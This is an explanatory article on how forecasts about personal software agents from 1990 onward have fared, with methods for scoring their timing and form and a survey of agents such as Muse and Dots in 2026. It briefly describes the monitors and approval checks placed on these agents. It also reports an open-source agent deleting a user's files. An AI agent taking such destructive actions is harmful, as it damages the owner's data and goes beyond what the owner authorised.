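# How well predictions about personal software agents have held up since the early 1990s

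## What a personal software agent is and what was promised

A personal software agent is a program that carries out tasks for one person, with some freedom over how and when it does them. Typical tasks are sorting mail, gathering news, booking travel, comparing prices and buying goods. Interface designers and artificial intelligence researchers were promoting the idea in the 1980s, and the computing press began covering it widely around 1994. Academics, companies and market analysts have been predicting when agents would arrive ever since, and most of the early dates have passed. Whether the forecasters were right depends a good deal on what they meant by an agent, and their definitions differed.

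### One errand, done two ways

An agent differs from an ordinary program in that a person delegates a goal to it and lets it choose the steps. Most personal computing since the 1980s has instead used direct manipulation, in which a person clicks, drags and types and the machine executes each command. The MIT researcher Pattie Maes wrote in *Intelligent Software*, a 1995 article for Scientific American, that under direct manipulation nothing happens until somebody gives an order.

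New Scientist's *Software's special agents* (1994) began with a reader who is due to go on holiday in less than a week and has booked neither a flight nor a room. If she books by direct manipulation on today's web, the computer searches quickly, but she has to direct every step herself. She opens an airline's site, enters cities and dates, reads the fares, and opens a second site to see whether it is cheaper. The cheap flight lands after the last bus, so she changes the date and starts again. Then she picks a seat, looks for a hotel, types her card number twice and copies two confirmations into her calendar.

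A traveller who delegates says only that she wants a week of walking, leaving Saturday, within a certain budget. The helper imagined in New Scientist would already have a record that she prefers walking to lying in the sun and where she likes to sit on each type of aircraft. It would search the travel agencies' computer systems and send video footage of several hotels to her office computer or her television.

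In *Intelligent Agents on the Internet*, Etzioni and Weld (1995) described the Internet Softbot, a prototype from their group at the University of Washington. A user could ask it to fetch all of a certain colleague's technical reports that were not already on the local machine. No single network command does that. The Softbot's planner first located the colleague's computer, connected to see which reports were there, and checked which of them the user already had. Only then did it plan the file transfers. It had to alternate between planning and acting because it lacked the information for a full plan at the start.

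To name the cheapest direct flight between two cities, a program must conclude that it has seen every relevant fare. Searching the internet as a whole can never justify that conclusion, but searching SABRE, the airline reservation system, might justify it for one pair of cities. The Softbot therefore recorded where its information was complete, and withdrew that record when it received an update that a fare had increased or a flight had been added.

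Delegation is also worthwhile only if stating the request is easier than doing the job, as Etzioni and Weld observed. That requires a way to express complicated wishes without writing formal logic, and some back-and-forth when a wish is badly put. A human assistant, for example, will point out that delivery by nine costs much less than delivery by eight. The Softbot of 1995 could do little of this, and it rarely ran for more than a few days before it needed rebooting.

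### The promise around 1990

Steve Jobs described agents as early as 1984. In a magazine interview that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reprinted, Jobs said that the computers of the day were tools, but that a future kind would resemble "a little person inside that box who starts to anticipate what you want". He expected this kind to start maturing in the late 1980s or early 1990s.

Alan Kay gave the idea more substance and argued for moving beyond the windows and icons of direct manipulation, which a group led by Kay had developed at Xerox's Palo Alto research center (PARC). Kay (1989), in *User Interface*, wrote that personal computing had so far concentrated on how people communicate with themselves and with their tools, and should now extend to their colleagues and their agents. By agents, Kay meant processes that serve as guide, coach and amanuensis. In a passage that Etzioni and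 Weld quote, Kay argued that nobody would want to spend hours looking through hundreds of networks holding trillions of items, so the work should go to background processes that could "successfully clone their users' goals and then carry them out".

In 1995, Nicholas Negroponte, the director of the MIT Media Lab, gave the personal software agent its lasting image. He wrote in *Being Digital* that the best metaphor for the interface between people and computers is a well-trained English butler, who answers the phone, recognizes the callers, interrupts only when appropriate and may tell a white lie for his employer. In the passage, which Elon University keeps in its database of predictions about the internet, Negroponte explains that such an agent must know a field and also its owner's tastes, inclinations and acquaintances in relation to that field, so a program that knows all about wine but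 not what its owner likes to drink would not qualify.

Apple had already shown a personal software agent in *Knowledge Navigator*, a video of under six minutes that accompanied a speech by its chief executive, John Sculley, at an education conference in 1987. The video is set around 2011. A professor opens a folding tablet, and a young man in a bow tie appears on the screen and reports his calls and schedule. Willison (2024), in *Apple's Knowledge Navigator concept video (1987)*, gives the agent's name as Phil. AppleInsider's *Apple Intelligence inches closer to Apple's 1987 Knowledge Navigator*, published in June 2024, describes the rest of the video. The professor asks for an article whose title he has forgotten, and Phil finds it and answers questions about its contents. Phil tries to telephone a colleague and immediately reports that she is unavailable. He brings up a map of universities,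 narrows it to those with a geography department, and copies thirty years of data at monthly intervals. When the colleague calls back, Phil keeps her waiting, announces her, and stays on the screen while the two professors work on a simulation over video. On his way out to lunch, the professor asks Phil to "find out if I can set up a meeting tomorrow morning with Tom".

AppleInsider judged that Apple's devices of 2024 matched 13 of the film's 16 details, or 81 percent. The count includes the tablet, the camera, the video call and the reading aloud of messages. It excludes the meeting with Tom, which is the film's clearest example of delegation, and delegation is what makes software an agent. AppleInsider considered the meeting separately and found that Siri, Apple's voice assistant, would send Tom a text message but could not settle the matter while its owner was at lunch.

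The film is also questionable as a forecast. According to Dubberly Design Office (2007), the firm of its creative director, Hugh Dubberly, the film took six weeks of work and had a production budget of about $60,000. The firm also gives a practical reason for the talking assistant, which is that without one the professor would have sat in silence, pointing mysteriously at a screen. The makers were illustrating existing ideas to help sell computers. Kay, who advised Apple at the time, said the main question about such videos was whether people wanted to use technology in this way, not whether the technology was probable.

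Mark Weiser, the head of computer science at Xerox PARC, attacked the idea of a computer butler in October 1992, at a meeting where Kay and Negroponte had both spoken that morning. *Does Ubiquitous Computing Need Interface Agents?* (Weiser, 1992) argued that people seldom know what they want clearly enough to delegate it, because they muddle through and never do quite the same thing twice. Weiser thought the best computer would be one that its user did not notice. In his example, an agent in a cockpit warns the pilot of a collision and tells him to go right and down, whereas a better cockpit gives him a continuous sense of the surrounding airspace, so that he avoids other aircraft as naturally as he avoids walking into a wall. Weiser conceded that agents suit some jobs, including filtering information and controlling who may interrupt. His objection matters when checking old forecasts because,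 if he was right, an errand could become easy without anyone delegating it.

### The kinds of agent

Forecasts made since 1990 refer to several kinds of program, and the kinds overlap.

An interface agent learns its owner's habits by watching what the owner does. In Maes's example, some mail programs in 1995 already let an executive write a rule that forwarded every message containing the word "meeting" to an assistant, and their makers sold these rules as agents. The agents that Maes's group built at MIT didn't need the rule. They detected that the executive always forwarded such messages and offered to take over. They could also query other users' agents about an unfamiliar message. Maes preferred this to the older approach of having engineers write down everything an assistant would need to know, which had produced no commercial agents after 40 years.

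A mobile agent is a program that moves from one computer to another across a network, does its work there, and returns with the result. The best-known attempt at this was Telescript, a programming language from the Californian company General Magic. The Economist's *Have data, will travel* (1994) said General Magic had pushed agent technology as far as any company to date. Every computer on an agent's route needed software that could run Telescript, and Etzioni and Weld noted in 1995 that few had it.

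Information agents search, filter or monitor sources for their owner. Shopping agents do the same with goods and prices, and some also have authority to buy.

A voice assistant, such as Siri or Amazon's Alexa, answers spoken requests or carries them out, usually one at a time.

A language-model agent uses a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, to plan and to operate tools, websites or a whole computer. Willison (2025), in *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, defines it as a model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model outputs a request for an action, such as a web search. Ordinary software performs the action and returns the result to the model, which then outputs its next request. The loop ends when a stopping condition is met. In the holiday example, each turn of the loop might be one fare search or one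 form to fill in.

### A word without an agreed meaning

None of these definitions became standard. Hyacinth Nwana (1996) wrote in *Software Agents*, a survey from the laboratories of the British telephone company BT, that the chance of agreeing on one was "nil". The word was already used for travel agents and estate agents, and within computing it covered many unrelated projects. Nwana cited an author who counted print monitors and automatic fax redial as simple agents. He also quoted the researcher Leonard Foner's complaint that most commercial "agents" had little autonomy beyond that of a regularly scheduled batch job.

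Researchers who tried to define agents strictly disagreed on the criteria. Nwana required a program to have at least two of three qualities, which were autonomy, learning and cooperation with other agents, and reserved "truly smart" for programs with all three, none of which existed. Etzioni and Weld listed six qualities that people had proposed, including a believable personality and the ability to move between machines. No agent then had all six. Their own Softbot could not move between machines, and they saw no reason why it should. They also used the word "agent" for programs that gave very different amounts of help, comparing them to a backseat driver who makes suggestions, a taxi driver who takes you to an address and leaves you there, and a concierge who spares you the journey. Early web search engines such as Lycos were taxi drivers in this comparison, so they counted as agents.

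In *Designing Agents as if People Mattered*, the designer Thomas Erickson addresses another source of confusion by separating what a program can do, such as starting actions and making plans without direct human control, from how it appears to the user, as something alive and often human. Either can exist without the other. Microsoft's Office Assistant, the animated paperclip that offered help with documents, had a face but very little autonomy, while the Softbot planned and acted without a face.

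Three decades later, people still disagreed about what "agent" meant. Willison asked people online for definitions, received 211, and used a language model to sort them into 13 groups. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has used the word for a feature that operates a web browser and for a kit for programmers. In October 2025 it told journalists that an agent is a system that works independently on behalf of the user, which Willison found far too vague. He now thinks that engineers, at least, have settled on defining an agent as tools in a loop. That definition helps engineers talk to one another, but it only describes how an agent works and doesn't specify how much of a task the user has handed over.

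The loose definition of "agent" is a serious problem for anyone checking a forecast, because the verdict can depend on which definition they use. Suppose a writer in 1995 had predicted that agents would be sorting most people's mail by 2005. If a forwarding rule counts as an agent, the technology was on sale before the prediction. If the program has to learn from its owner, a spam filter that the owner trains might count. If it has to decide what deserves an answer and then write one, 2005 is much too early. The same ambiguity appears in *Making Knowledge Navigator* (Dubberly, 2024), which matches the film's technologies to later products and lists both Siri (2011) and ChatGPT (2022) beside "intelligent agents". The film was right to the year if Siri counts, and eleven years early if only ChatGPT does.

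The sensible test sets aside both the face and the machinery and asks what the person handed over: a goal, with the steps left to the program, or merely a command. By that test several of the best-known products sold or discussed as agents are weak examples, but they are the ones that forecasters had in view:

- Telescript, 1994
- Office Assistant, 1996
- Siri, 2011
- Alexa, 2014
- ChatGPT, 2022
- Always-on agents, 2026

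## Choosing forecasts and scoring them for timing and form

### Collecting the forecasts

Forecasts about agents are scattered across three decades of magazines, books and market studies. Elon University's *Early 1990s Internet Predictions Database* includes many of the early ones among its more than 4,200 statements about the future of computer networks, made by about 1,000 people from 1990 to 1995. Janna Anderson, a professor at Elon, compiled it in 2003 with the help of 65 undergraduates and funding from the university and Pew Research. One of its subject headings covers both intelligent agents and artificial intelligence.

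The team spent a month listing 200 "Internet personalities" of the period, then eight months searching for their names in books, newspaper and periodical databases, and three web search engines. Elon University says the searchers also kept predictions by anyone else they came across, which expanded the list from 200 names to 1,000. They found usable statements in nearly 500 publications.

A search that starts from prominent names finds mostly prominent people, and the most prolific writers supply the most statements. Elon acknowledges that its collection slightly overrepresents Bill Gates and Nicholas Negroponte, who each published a book of predictions in 1995. Journalists chose many of the other statements, and they probably heard more from believers than from doubters, because people building agents had a product or a laboratory to talk about and people who thought agents were a dead end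 usually worked on something else. Elon also warns that reporters and editors may have altered the quotations.

Browsing by subject heading can also miss relevant predictions. Elon University's *Understanding Search Fields in the Early ’90s Predictions Database* explains that the compilers put each statement under a single heading, even where several would fit. For example, Gordon Bell, who had led the development of the VAX computer at Digital Equipment Corporation, told the magazine Upside that one of the biggest disappointments by 2000 would be "agents that do useful things". Elon University files this under information infrastructure, so a reader who browses only the heading for intelligent agents will miss it. The labels for people's expertise are even less reliable, since one coder assigned each label and only one other person checked it. They aren't good enough for comparing, say,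 scientists with journalists.

The compilers did not judge any of the predictions, because in 2003 they thought it was too soon to tell whether most of them were right. Their collection stops at the end of 1995 and covers only networks. Later forecasts, and most of those in market studies, have to come from the original publications.

Famous quotations are quicker to collect than other forecasts, but they make a biased sample. New Statesman (2016) recommended the Elon database to readers who wanted to have fun with "weird and wonderful predictions". One of its examples came from Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, who in 1995 was looking forward to the day when his daughter would find a rolled-up color screen in her cereal packet and stick it to the fridge. His wish has no date, so it can't be scored for timing, and people repeat it because it is odd. Elon University has its own selection,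 *The Top 25 Brief But Biting Internet Quotes of 1990-1995*. Statements are chosen for such lists because they are short and sharp, which checkable forecasts that give a year and a percentage of users tend not to be.

Writers also pick quotations to suit an argument. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, an article for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, observed that authors who think long-range forecasting works list a few forecasts that look prescient, while those who think it hopeless list a few that failed badly. Upside also asked its five technologists what the biggest surprise of the decade would be, and John Warnock, the head of the software company Adobe, put agents first. A writer could make the industry of 1994 look keen on agents by quoting only Warnock, or skeptical by quoting only Bell.

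The remedy is to read a source in full and select every forecast that meets fixed conditions, before checking how any of them turned out.

### Which forecasts qualify

To receive a timing score, a forecast needs four things:

- a source that somebody can look up
- the date on which the forecaster made it
- an event that an outsider could check
- a resolution date, which is the year by which the event was due

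Many forecasts lack at least one of these. Muehlhauser tried to measure how accurate forecasts of ten years or more had been, but found it hard to learn much, partly because so many were too imprecise to judge. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), a commissioned study, aimed to verify at least 400 such forecasts, but Muehlhauser found its results difficult to learn from too. Luu audited the records of several well-known futurists and found most predictions by Alvin Toffler, who wrote *Future Shock*, too vague to score.

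A forecast can be vague even when it has a date. Elon University records that the company of the futurist Daniel Burrus predicted in 1990 "the growth of electronic agents by the late 1990s". The deadline is clearly the end of 1999, but there is no event to check. An increase from ten users to twenty would have counted as growth. The source is also doubtful. The entry cites a page on the company's own website titled "Accurate Technology Predictions". No company had a website in January 1990, so the page must be later than the prediction, and its title suggests that the company chose which of its predictions to list. This forecast gets no timing score.

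Undated predictions can still be scored for form. In a Wired column excerpted by Elon University, Negroponte imagined shopping agents that would sift offers for their owners and tell sellers what the owners wanted without revealing who they were. He gave no year in that passage, so it can be scored only on how he thought such agents would work and whom they would deal with.

Some statements can't be scored for either timing or form. In 1994, Steve Steinberg of Wired warned that companies linking their products with intelligent agents risked badly disappointing their customers, as database companies had done in the 1980s by promising software that understood plain English. Elon University counts the warning as a prediction, but it gives no date by which to judge it and describes no particular agent, so it is useful only as evidence that people were voicing doubts at the time.

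Requiring a date excludes from the timing record everyone who was too cautious to name a year. The people who did name one were probably more confident than their colleagues, so their missed dates may overstate how wrong the field as a whole was.

### How a date can mislead

Elon's entry for Bell's remark gives three conflicting dates. The introductory text calls the interview "a 1995 article", the date field gives January 1, 1994, and the citation gives volume 6, issue 10, which was the October 1994 issue. The entry also names five technologists but prints only four answers, one of them attributed to "Robert Myhrvold". It seems to have merged the names of two participants, Nathan Myhrvold of Microsoft and Robert Lucky of the research company Bellcore, and left out Lucky's answer.

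Elon University's database evidently uses January 1 as a placeholder when its compilers knew only the year. Steinberg's warning has that date, although the link leads to Wired's seventh issue of 1994, and so does Negroponte's column, although the link leads to the third issue of 1995. An interview with Pattie Maes in the fourth issue of 1995 is also dated January 1.

A one-year error in a forecast's date matters most when the forecaster allowed only a few years. Suppose somebody interviewed with Bell had predicted that a certain kind of agent would be on sale by 2000, and it went on sale in 2020. Counting from 1994, the agent took 26 years instead of 6, or 4.3 times as long. Counting from 1995, it took 25 years instead of 5, or 5 times as long. If the prediction had been "in six years" instead of "by 2000", the wrong starting date would have moved the resolution date too. It is safest to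 take the date from the publication itself and to count in whole years, since few of these forecasts are precise enough to justify smaller units.

### Scoring the timing

Some earlier audits gave each forecast a single verdict on both what happened and when. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) describes how a panel of technologists and futurists judged fewer than half of these forecasts "good and timely". Separate scores for timing and form would distinguish the forecasts that were wrong from those that were merely early.

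Before dating an event, we have to decide which of three levels it must reach to count. At the demonstration level, a working program has done the job in front of witnesses or in a laboratory. At the product level, an ordinary person can buy the program or sign up for it. At the routine-use level, a stated share of people use it as a normal way of doing the job.

Decades can separate these levels. *Predicting the AI Interface 30 Years Ago* (Nielsen, 2026) dates the first demonstration of the computer mouse to 1968 and its widespread use to the mid-1990s. A forecast of "the mouse" for 1980 would have been too late for the first demonstration and too early for widespread use.

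Some forecasts give a different date for each level. In *Intelligent Software Agents on the Internet*, a Dutch university thesis that the journal First Monday published in 1997, Hermans expected software that could search as effectively as a research librarian to be available in 1998, and "a significant number of users" to be using it near the year 2000. The first date is for a product on sale and the second is for routine use. Only the first forecast can receive a definite score, because nobody knows how many users Hermans would have called significant. Where a forecast's wording leaves the level open, the lower level applies, to give the forecaster the benefit of the doubt.

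The lag ratio then compares the time the event took with the time the forecaster allowed:

**lag ratio = (year of the event − year of the forecast) ÷ (resolution date − year of the forecast)**

A ratio of 1 means the event happened on time, 3 means it took three times as long as expected, and 0.5 means it took half as long. Counting only the years late would give very different errors the same score. If one event took 10 years instead of 2 and another took 28 instead of 20, both were 8 years late, but the first forecast was off by a factor of 5 and the second by a factor of only 1.4. Someone correcting a new forecast needs the factor, because new forecasts also differ in how many years they allow.

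The ratio exaggerates small delays in short forecasts. An event expected within a year that took two has a ratio of 2, which few people would call a serious failure. The number of years allowed is therefore worth recording beside every ratio. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) tested nine attributes of forecasts and found that only the forecasting method and the time horizon had a statistically significant influence on accuracy. Shorter horizons gave more accurate forecasts, which is another reason to record the years allowed.

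When a forecaster gives a range of years, the resolution date is the last year of the range, because the forecast has not failed before then. For example, some of the experts Hermans cites thought in 1995 that people would be able to rely on agents for complete security of their personal information within ten to twenty-five years. The resolution date for that forecast is 2020.

The lag ratio does not apply to Bell's remark because he predicted that something would not happen, and an event that doesn't happen has no arrival date. A negative forecast is either right or wrong on its resolution date.

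Unresolved forecasts, whose events have not happened by the end of 2026, are the hardest to score. Their final lag ratios are unknown, but each will be at least the ratio it would have if the event happened now. Leaving these forecasts out would make the forecasters look more accurate than they were, because it would remove the worst failures. Suppose that two people in 1996 each predicted an event within ten years. One event happened in 2011, a ratio of 1.5, and the other still hasn't happened, a ratio of at least 3. The resolved forecast alone would suggest that events take 50% longer than people expect. With both, the average ratio is at least 2.25, and it will rise every year until the second event happens.

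A minimum below 1 is not evidence against a forecast. If somebody predicted in 2024 that agents would do a certain job by 2028, the minimum is 0.5 because two of the four years have passed. The forecast can only be late after its resolution date.

### Strict and loose readings

Because "agent" has no agreed meaning, each forecast needs two readings. On a strict reading, an event has happened only if people really delegate the task. On a loose reading, recommendations, alerts and filters also count, though they do only part of the task and leave the rest to the person. Each forecast therefore gets two scores for timing and two for form.

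The loose reading of "agent" matches how many people used the word in the 1990s. Hermans reported an expectation that by 1997 about a quarter of PC and workstation users would say they had used a product containing agents, and added that they might mean only wizards, the step-by-step helpers for tasks such as making a table or installing a program. It would be unfair to hold a forecast that counted wizards to a standard of full delegation, and misleading to treat wizards as fulfilling a forecast that promised full delegation.

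The verdict on a forecast is fairly reliable when its strict and loose scores are close together. If the scores are far apart, the verdict depends mainly on the definitions used, and the forecast should not count for much in any overall estimate.

### Scoring the form

The form score is a mark from 0 to 1 for how closely the thing that arrived resembles the description. It has four parts:

- **Task:** what the person hands over, such as sorting mail or buying a product.
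- **Method:** how the program does it, for example by following rules that its owner wrote, by moving from machine to machine, or by learning from examples.
- **Interface:** how the person and the program communicate, whether by typing, by speech or through an animated face.
- **Business arrangement:** who supplies the program, who pays for it, and whom it deals with.

Each part gets 1 if it came out as described, 0.5 if it partly did, and 0 if it did not. The form score is the average across the parts that the forecaster described. An undated vision or unresolved forecast is compared with the nearest thing in existence at the end of 2026.

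A forecast by the usability expert Jakob Nielsen shows why the parts need separate marks. In 1993 he predicted that ordinary users would write their own programs by showing the computer examples and drawing "before" and "after" patterns on the screen. Three decades later, many people without training do make programs, but by describing what they want to a language model in plain English. The forecast gets 1 for the task and 0 for the method, so its form score on those two parts is 0.5. Nielsen also gave himself half credit when he graded the forecast in 2026.

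Scoring only the parts that a forecaster mentioned favors vague forecasts. A person who predicted only that "computers will buy things for us" can get a perfect score on one part, while a person who also described the method and the business arrangement can be wrong on three. A form score therefore means little without the number of parts it covers.

The scores also depend on judgment. Fye and colleagues studied how much interpretation a forecast needs before anything in it can be measured, and most forecasts about agents need a good deal. Recording the reason for each score at least lets someone else challenge it.

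### A purchase forecast from 1995

Hermans reports a forecast that tests nearly all of these rules. It was that "over ten years" a quarter of PC and workstation users would let an agent anticipate their needs, find candidate products and make the purchase.

Hermans took this forecast from a May 1995 study by Peter Janca, so it dates from 1995, not 1997, when First Monday published the thesis. The predicted event is routine use by a quarter of the people using PCs and workstations at the time in question.

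The resolution date is less certain, because "over ten years" is ambiguous. It probably means "ten years from now", which makes the forecast due in 2005. Hermans was writing at Tilburg University in the Netherlands, and the Dutch phrase *over tien jaar* has that meaning. If it meant "more than ten years from now", the forecast would have no resolution date and could never fail.

On the strict reading, the agent has to do all three things. It must anticipate a need that its owner has not expressed, choose a product, and spend the owner's money. A program that finds and buys a kettle when somebody tells it to has done only two of the three. Whether a quarter of users delegate this much in 2026 is a question for the adoption figures. If they do not, the forecast is unresolved and its lag ratio is at least

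(2026 − 1995) ÷ (2005 − 1995) = 31 ÷ 10 = 3.1

and it rises by 0.1 with every further year. If the event happened in 2030, the final ratio would be 3.5.

On the loose reading, a shop's automatic recommendations count because they suggest products a customer might want, though the customer still decides and pays. If a quarter of computer users were already buying things on such recommendations by 2005, the forecast was on time or early. Its ratio would then be 1 or less on the loose reading and 3.1 or more on the other.

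The form score covers only the task, because the forecast, as Hermans reports it, specifies no method, interface or business arrangement. Recommendations score 0.5 on the loose reading, because the customer still has to do the buying. An agent that searches and pays, but only on request, also scores 0.5 on the strict reading. Only a program that does all three things scores 1.

Hermans also reports an earlier date from the same study. By 2000, according to some of the experts whom Janca questioned, a quarter of users might trust an agent to make a purchase, though probably not of a car or a house. This version does not require the agent to anticipate anything, so it describes an easier event, and it allows only five years. The choice of version and of starting date changes the result considerably:

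| Version of the forecast | Years allowed | Lag ratio if still unmet in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent anticipates, chooses and buys, 1995 to 2005 | 10 | at least 3.1 |
| The same, misdated to its publication in 1997 | 10 | at least 2.9 |
| Agent chooses and buys, 1995 to 2000 | 5 | at least 6.2 |

A critic of agents would naturally quote the version for 2000, while a defender would quote the one for 2005. The version for 2000 is also more tentative, because it describes what users "may" do rather than what they will do. Some of the experts were sure that people would never let an agent buy goods for them. A fair record has to include both versions and the dissent, but it should not count the two dates as independent failures, because they come from the same group of people answering related questions.

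### Nielsen's audit of his own forecasts

Nielsen's audit covers his own paper *Noncommand User Interfaces* (1993) and *The Anti-Mac Interface* (1996), which he wrote with Don Gentner at Sun Microsystems. Both papers predicted that people would stop giving computers precise commands and that computers would work out what people wanted.

Nielsen graded the tables already in the papers rather than picking out his best quotations, which gave him 12 predictions from 1993 and 11 from 1996. He scored each from 0 to 100 percent for how well it matched the products of 2026. The 1993 scores add up to 855 and the 1996 scores to 780, so both papers average 71 percent.

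He gave himself 100 percent for predicting that computers would interpret what users want instead of obeying orders literally, 95 percent for predicting that language would replace pointing, and 90 percent for predicting that users and computers would share control. He had also expected people and computers to stop taking turns, and gave himself 60 percent because most chatbots still wait for the user to finish. His lowest score, 25 percent, was for predicting that users would spend years learning an expert interface, when the interface that succeeded needed hardly any learning.

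Grading whole tables protects well against choosing only the successes. The marks also measure how much of a detailed description came true, which a lag ratio does not. Nielsen acknowledges the conflict of interest in marking his own work, publishes every mark, and invites readers to change them.

Nielsen doesn't penalize delay because, he says, it affected nearly every prediction. A prediction that came true in 1997 can therefore get the same mark as one that came true in 2025. AppleInsider's tally for the *Knowledge Navigator* film has the same limitation. When a prediction has no resolution date, its mark can go up whenever somebody releases a new product, and it never counts as late. Nielsen calls his grade provisional and expects some of the marks to rise over the next ten years.

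Gentner and Nielsen (1996) reversed Apple's design principles to see what would follow. They presented this as a mental exercise, like physicists imagining a world that breaks one of their basic assumptions. Their vision is undated, so it should be scored for form only.

A table in the 1993 paper listed the generations of computing and put noncommand interfaces for "everybody" in a generation starting in 1996. Nielsen now dates their arrival to 2023, which gives a lag ratio of (2023 − 1993) ÷ (1996 − 1993), or 10. The ratio is somewhat harsh, because the paper also correctly called a full system unlikely within ten years. Still, a reader in 1993 who planned around the table would have been far more misled than the paper's average mark of 71 percent suggests.

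The average also has no baseline to compare it with. As Nielsen concedes, a 1993 prediction that people would keep pointing and clicking for another three decades would have been right for nearly the whole period. That prediction would score poorly in an audit of 2026 alone.

Nielsen does count time when he grades newer forecasts. In January 2026 he published 18 predictions for the year, and in July he marked each for how much of it had come true so far. In that review, *2026 AI and UX Predictions* (Nielsen, 2026), he considers a prediction on schedule if its mark is near 50 percent, because half the year has gone, and in serious trouble only if its mark is far below 40 percent. He gave his prediction that AI progress would keep accelerating 68 percent, which put it ahead of schedule.

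## What personal agents do and who uses them at the end of 2026

To score old forecasts, we need a fixed description of how things turned out. In early December 2026, adults in the United States, Canada and Britain can sign up for free for an agent that searches shops, reads their mail and prepares orders while they do something else, but few have. Both availability and use matter because some forecasters promised a product, while others promised that a large share of people would use it.

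### What agents do alone and where they stop

Meta released its agent, Muse, in the United States on September 8, 2026, and OpenAI followed with Dots three weeks later. Each Muse or Dot has its own computer in the cloud, so it keeps working after its owner closes the app. Scribner (2026), in *The 5 biggest announcements from OpenAI's blockbuster AI conference*, called Dots OpenAI's biggest consumer bet.

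The owner of a Dot gives it a goal, and the Dot sends back progress updates and questions. According to Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*, it can reach more than 4,000 apps through plugins. At first, it can access only its own computer. Voorhees (2026), in *OpenAI’s Dots*, described setting one up in the days after the launch. It asked for each further tool when a task required it, at a pace Voorhees found natural. Each person could have only one Dot, it could connect to only one Mac at a time, and its owner could not search the single long conversation in which all its work appeared.

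When a Dot has no task, it looks for ways to help, and during that time it can read its owner's apps but cannot send messages or change anything. Riley reports that one early tester's agent noticed he had forgotten to bill a publication, prepared the invoice, and waited for his approval before sending it. Anticipating needs was the most ambitious part of the 1995 purchase forecast that Hermans reported, and an agent on sale has now done it for an invoice. Any action that could affect the owner's accounts or share information must first pass a check called auto-review, and a separate monitoring system can stop the agent altogether.

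Muse similarly takes some actions on its own and needs approval for others. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) lists opening a browser, filling out forms and negotiating on the owner's behalf among its abilities, and ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026) adds ordering groceries and calling customer service. Muse must get the owner's approval before it sends an email or makes a purchase. Owners can also let it read their email without letting it send any.

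A second program, the Sentinel, enforces these limits. It runs separately from Muse on the same cloud computer, and nothing Muse does reaches the internet without the Sentinel's approval. The Sentinel can allow an action, block it, or refer it to the owner, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Meta's executives told Axios that they didn't want it to refer everything, because people who must approve every small step start approving without looking. Muse therefore goes ahead with low-risk tasks that its owner has already authorized.

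The newer agents work for longer than those of a year earlier and start some jobs themselves, but a person usually still has to agree before they send messages or spend money. OpenAI launched an earlier product, ChatGPT agent, in July 2025. One of the sample requests in *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) was to plan and buy the ingredients for a Japanese breakfast for four. The user had to step in at the checkout, according to *ChatGPT Agent*, an entry in the AI Agent Index, a catalogue kept at MIT. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches powerful ChatGPT agent that automates complex tasks* reported that the user also had to watch while the agent sent an email, and that it refused bank transfers by default.

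An agent with more freedom can destroy data by accident. Summer Yue, who works at Meta, posted that OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people install on their own computers, had deleted files from her Mac. Axios cites her case as one of several recent ones.

Google and Apple now let people delegate tasks through products they already use. Google's assistant, Gemini, can phone a restaurant and accept a later table than the user wanted, within limits the user approves before the call. Google Search can read the contents of a person's Google Wallet, but paying takes a separate step. In Apple's example, its rebuilt Siri finds the free Saturdays in a calendar and puts them into a draft email. This is close to the meeting with Tom in Apple's 1987 film, but the user still has to send the email and deal with the reply. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) links to its reports on all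 three products.

### One purchase, step by step

GeekRadar's main example is an order for a particular pair of shoes, which have to arrive in time for a birthday. With Muse, the errand goes like this:

1. The owner describes the shoes, the size and the date in the Muse app or in WhatsApp, and can then close it.
2. Muse opens a browser on its cloud computer and compares sizes, prices and delivery estimates. At some shops it can work through the owner's account, which lets it reorder something or look up an earlier order. At others it has to find its way around the website as a person would.
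3. It prepares an order and returns to the owner with it.
4. The owner checks the shoes, the seller and the arrival date, and approves the purchase or changes it. Meta requires this approval for every purchase, even if the owner has already connected the shop and saved a card.
5. A separate service pays. With Link, a digital wallet from the payments company Stripe, this can be a virtual card that works only for the approved purchase, so Muse never has the real card number.

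This counts as delegation, and the work left to the owner is small but important. The virtual card protects against theft and overspending, but GeekRadar points out that it doesn't prevent the agent from buying shoes in the wrong size if the price is right. The owner can also watch the browser during the search, take control of it or stop the task. A standing request, such as looking out for a gift, can run for days.

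Travel is similar. In *"점심 약속 언제 잡을까" 물었더니*, Seo (2026), a South Korean reporter who used Dots for four days, asked it for transport and a place to stay for a weekend in the coastal city of Gangneung. Dots looked up train times and lodging sites, and compared the places to stay by price, distance from the sights and ease of access from the station. It narrowed the list to those on a bus route and found the booking page. This covers most of what the traveller in New Scientist's 1994 article needed, though Dots left the booking to the reporter.

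Seo also asked which days the following week were free for lunch. Dots listed the gaps in the calendar and offered to check the locations of the appointments before and after lunch to allow for travel time. It then pointed out that the registration deadline for an event that same week was that day.

These tests show that the products exist and can complete ordinary errands. They are much weaker evidence of reliability, because a journalist who tries five or ten tasks cannot tell an agent that fails one time in twenty from one that fails one time in two hundred. That difference would determine whether the agent was worth having for someone who delegates every purchase. OpenAI tells users to review consequential work because Dots "can still make mistakes".

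### How many people have an agent

Muse has the clearest public count. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told analysts on October 21 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts (Veiga 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). By November 9 the figure had passed 11 million (Ingham 2026, *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks*).

Those two countries have roughly 300 million adults, so 11 million accounts amount to less than 4% of them. The share who regularly delegate errands to Muse is presumably lower, since many people try a new free service once and forget about it. The share who let it buy things must be lower still.

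Dots has had less time to spread. At launch, OpenAI offered it only to ChatGPT Pro and Business Premium subscribers. On December 2 it reached Britain and the European Union, where the cheaper Plus plan also included it, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new Dots feature launches in the UK and EU today*. OpenAI's British partners include the supermarket Tesco, the department store John Lewis and the restaurant booking service OpenTable. These partnerships make errands easier to complete, but they are not evidence that anyone is delegating them.

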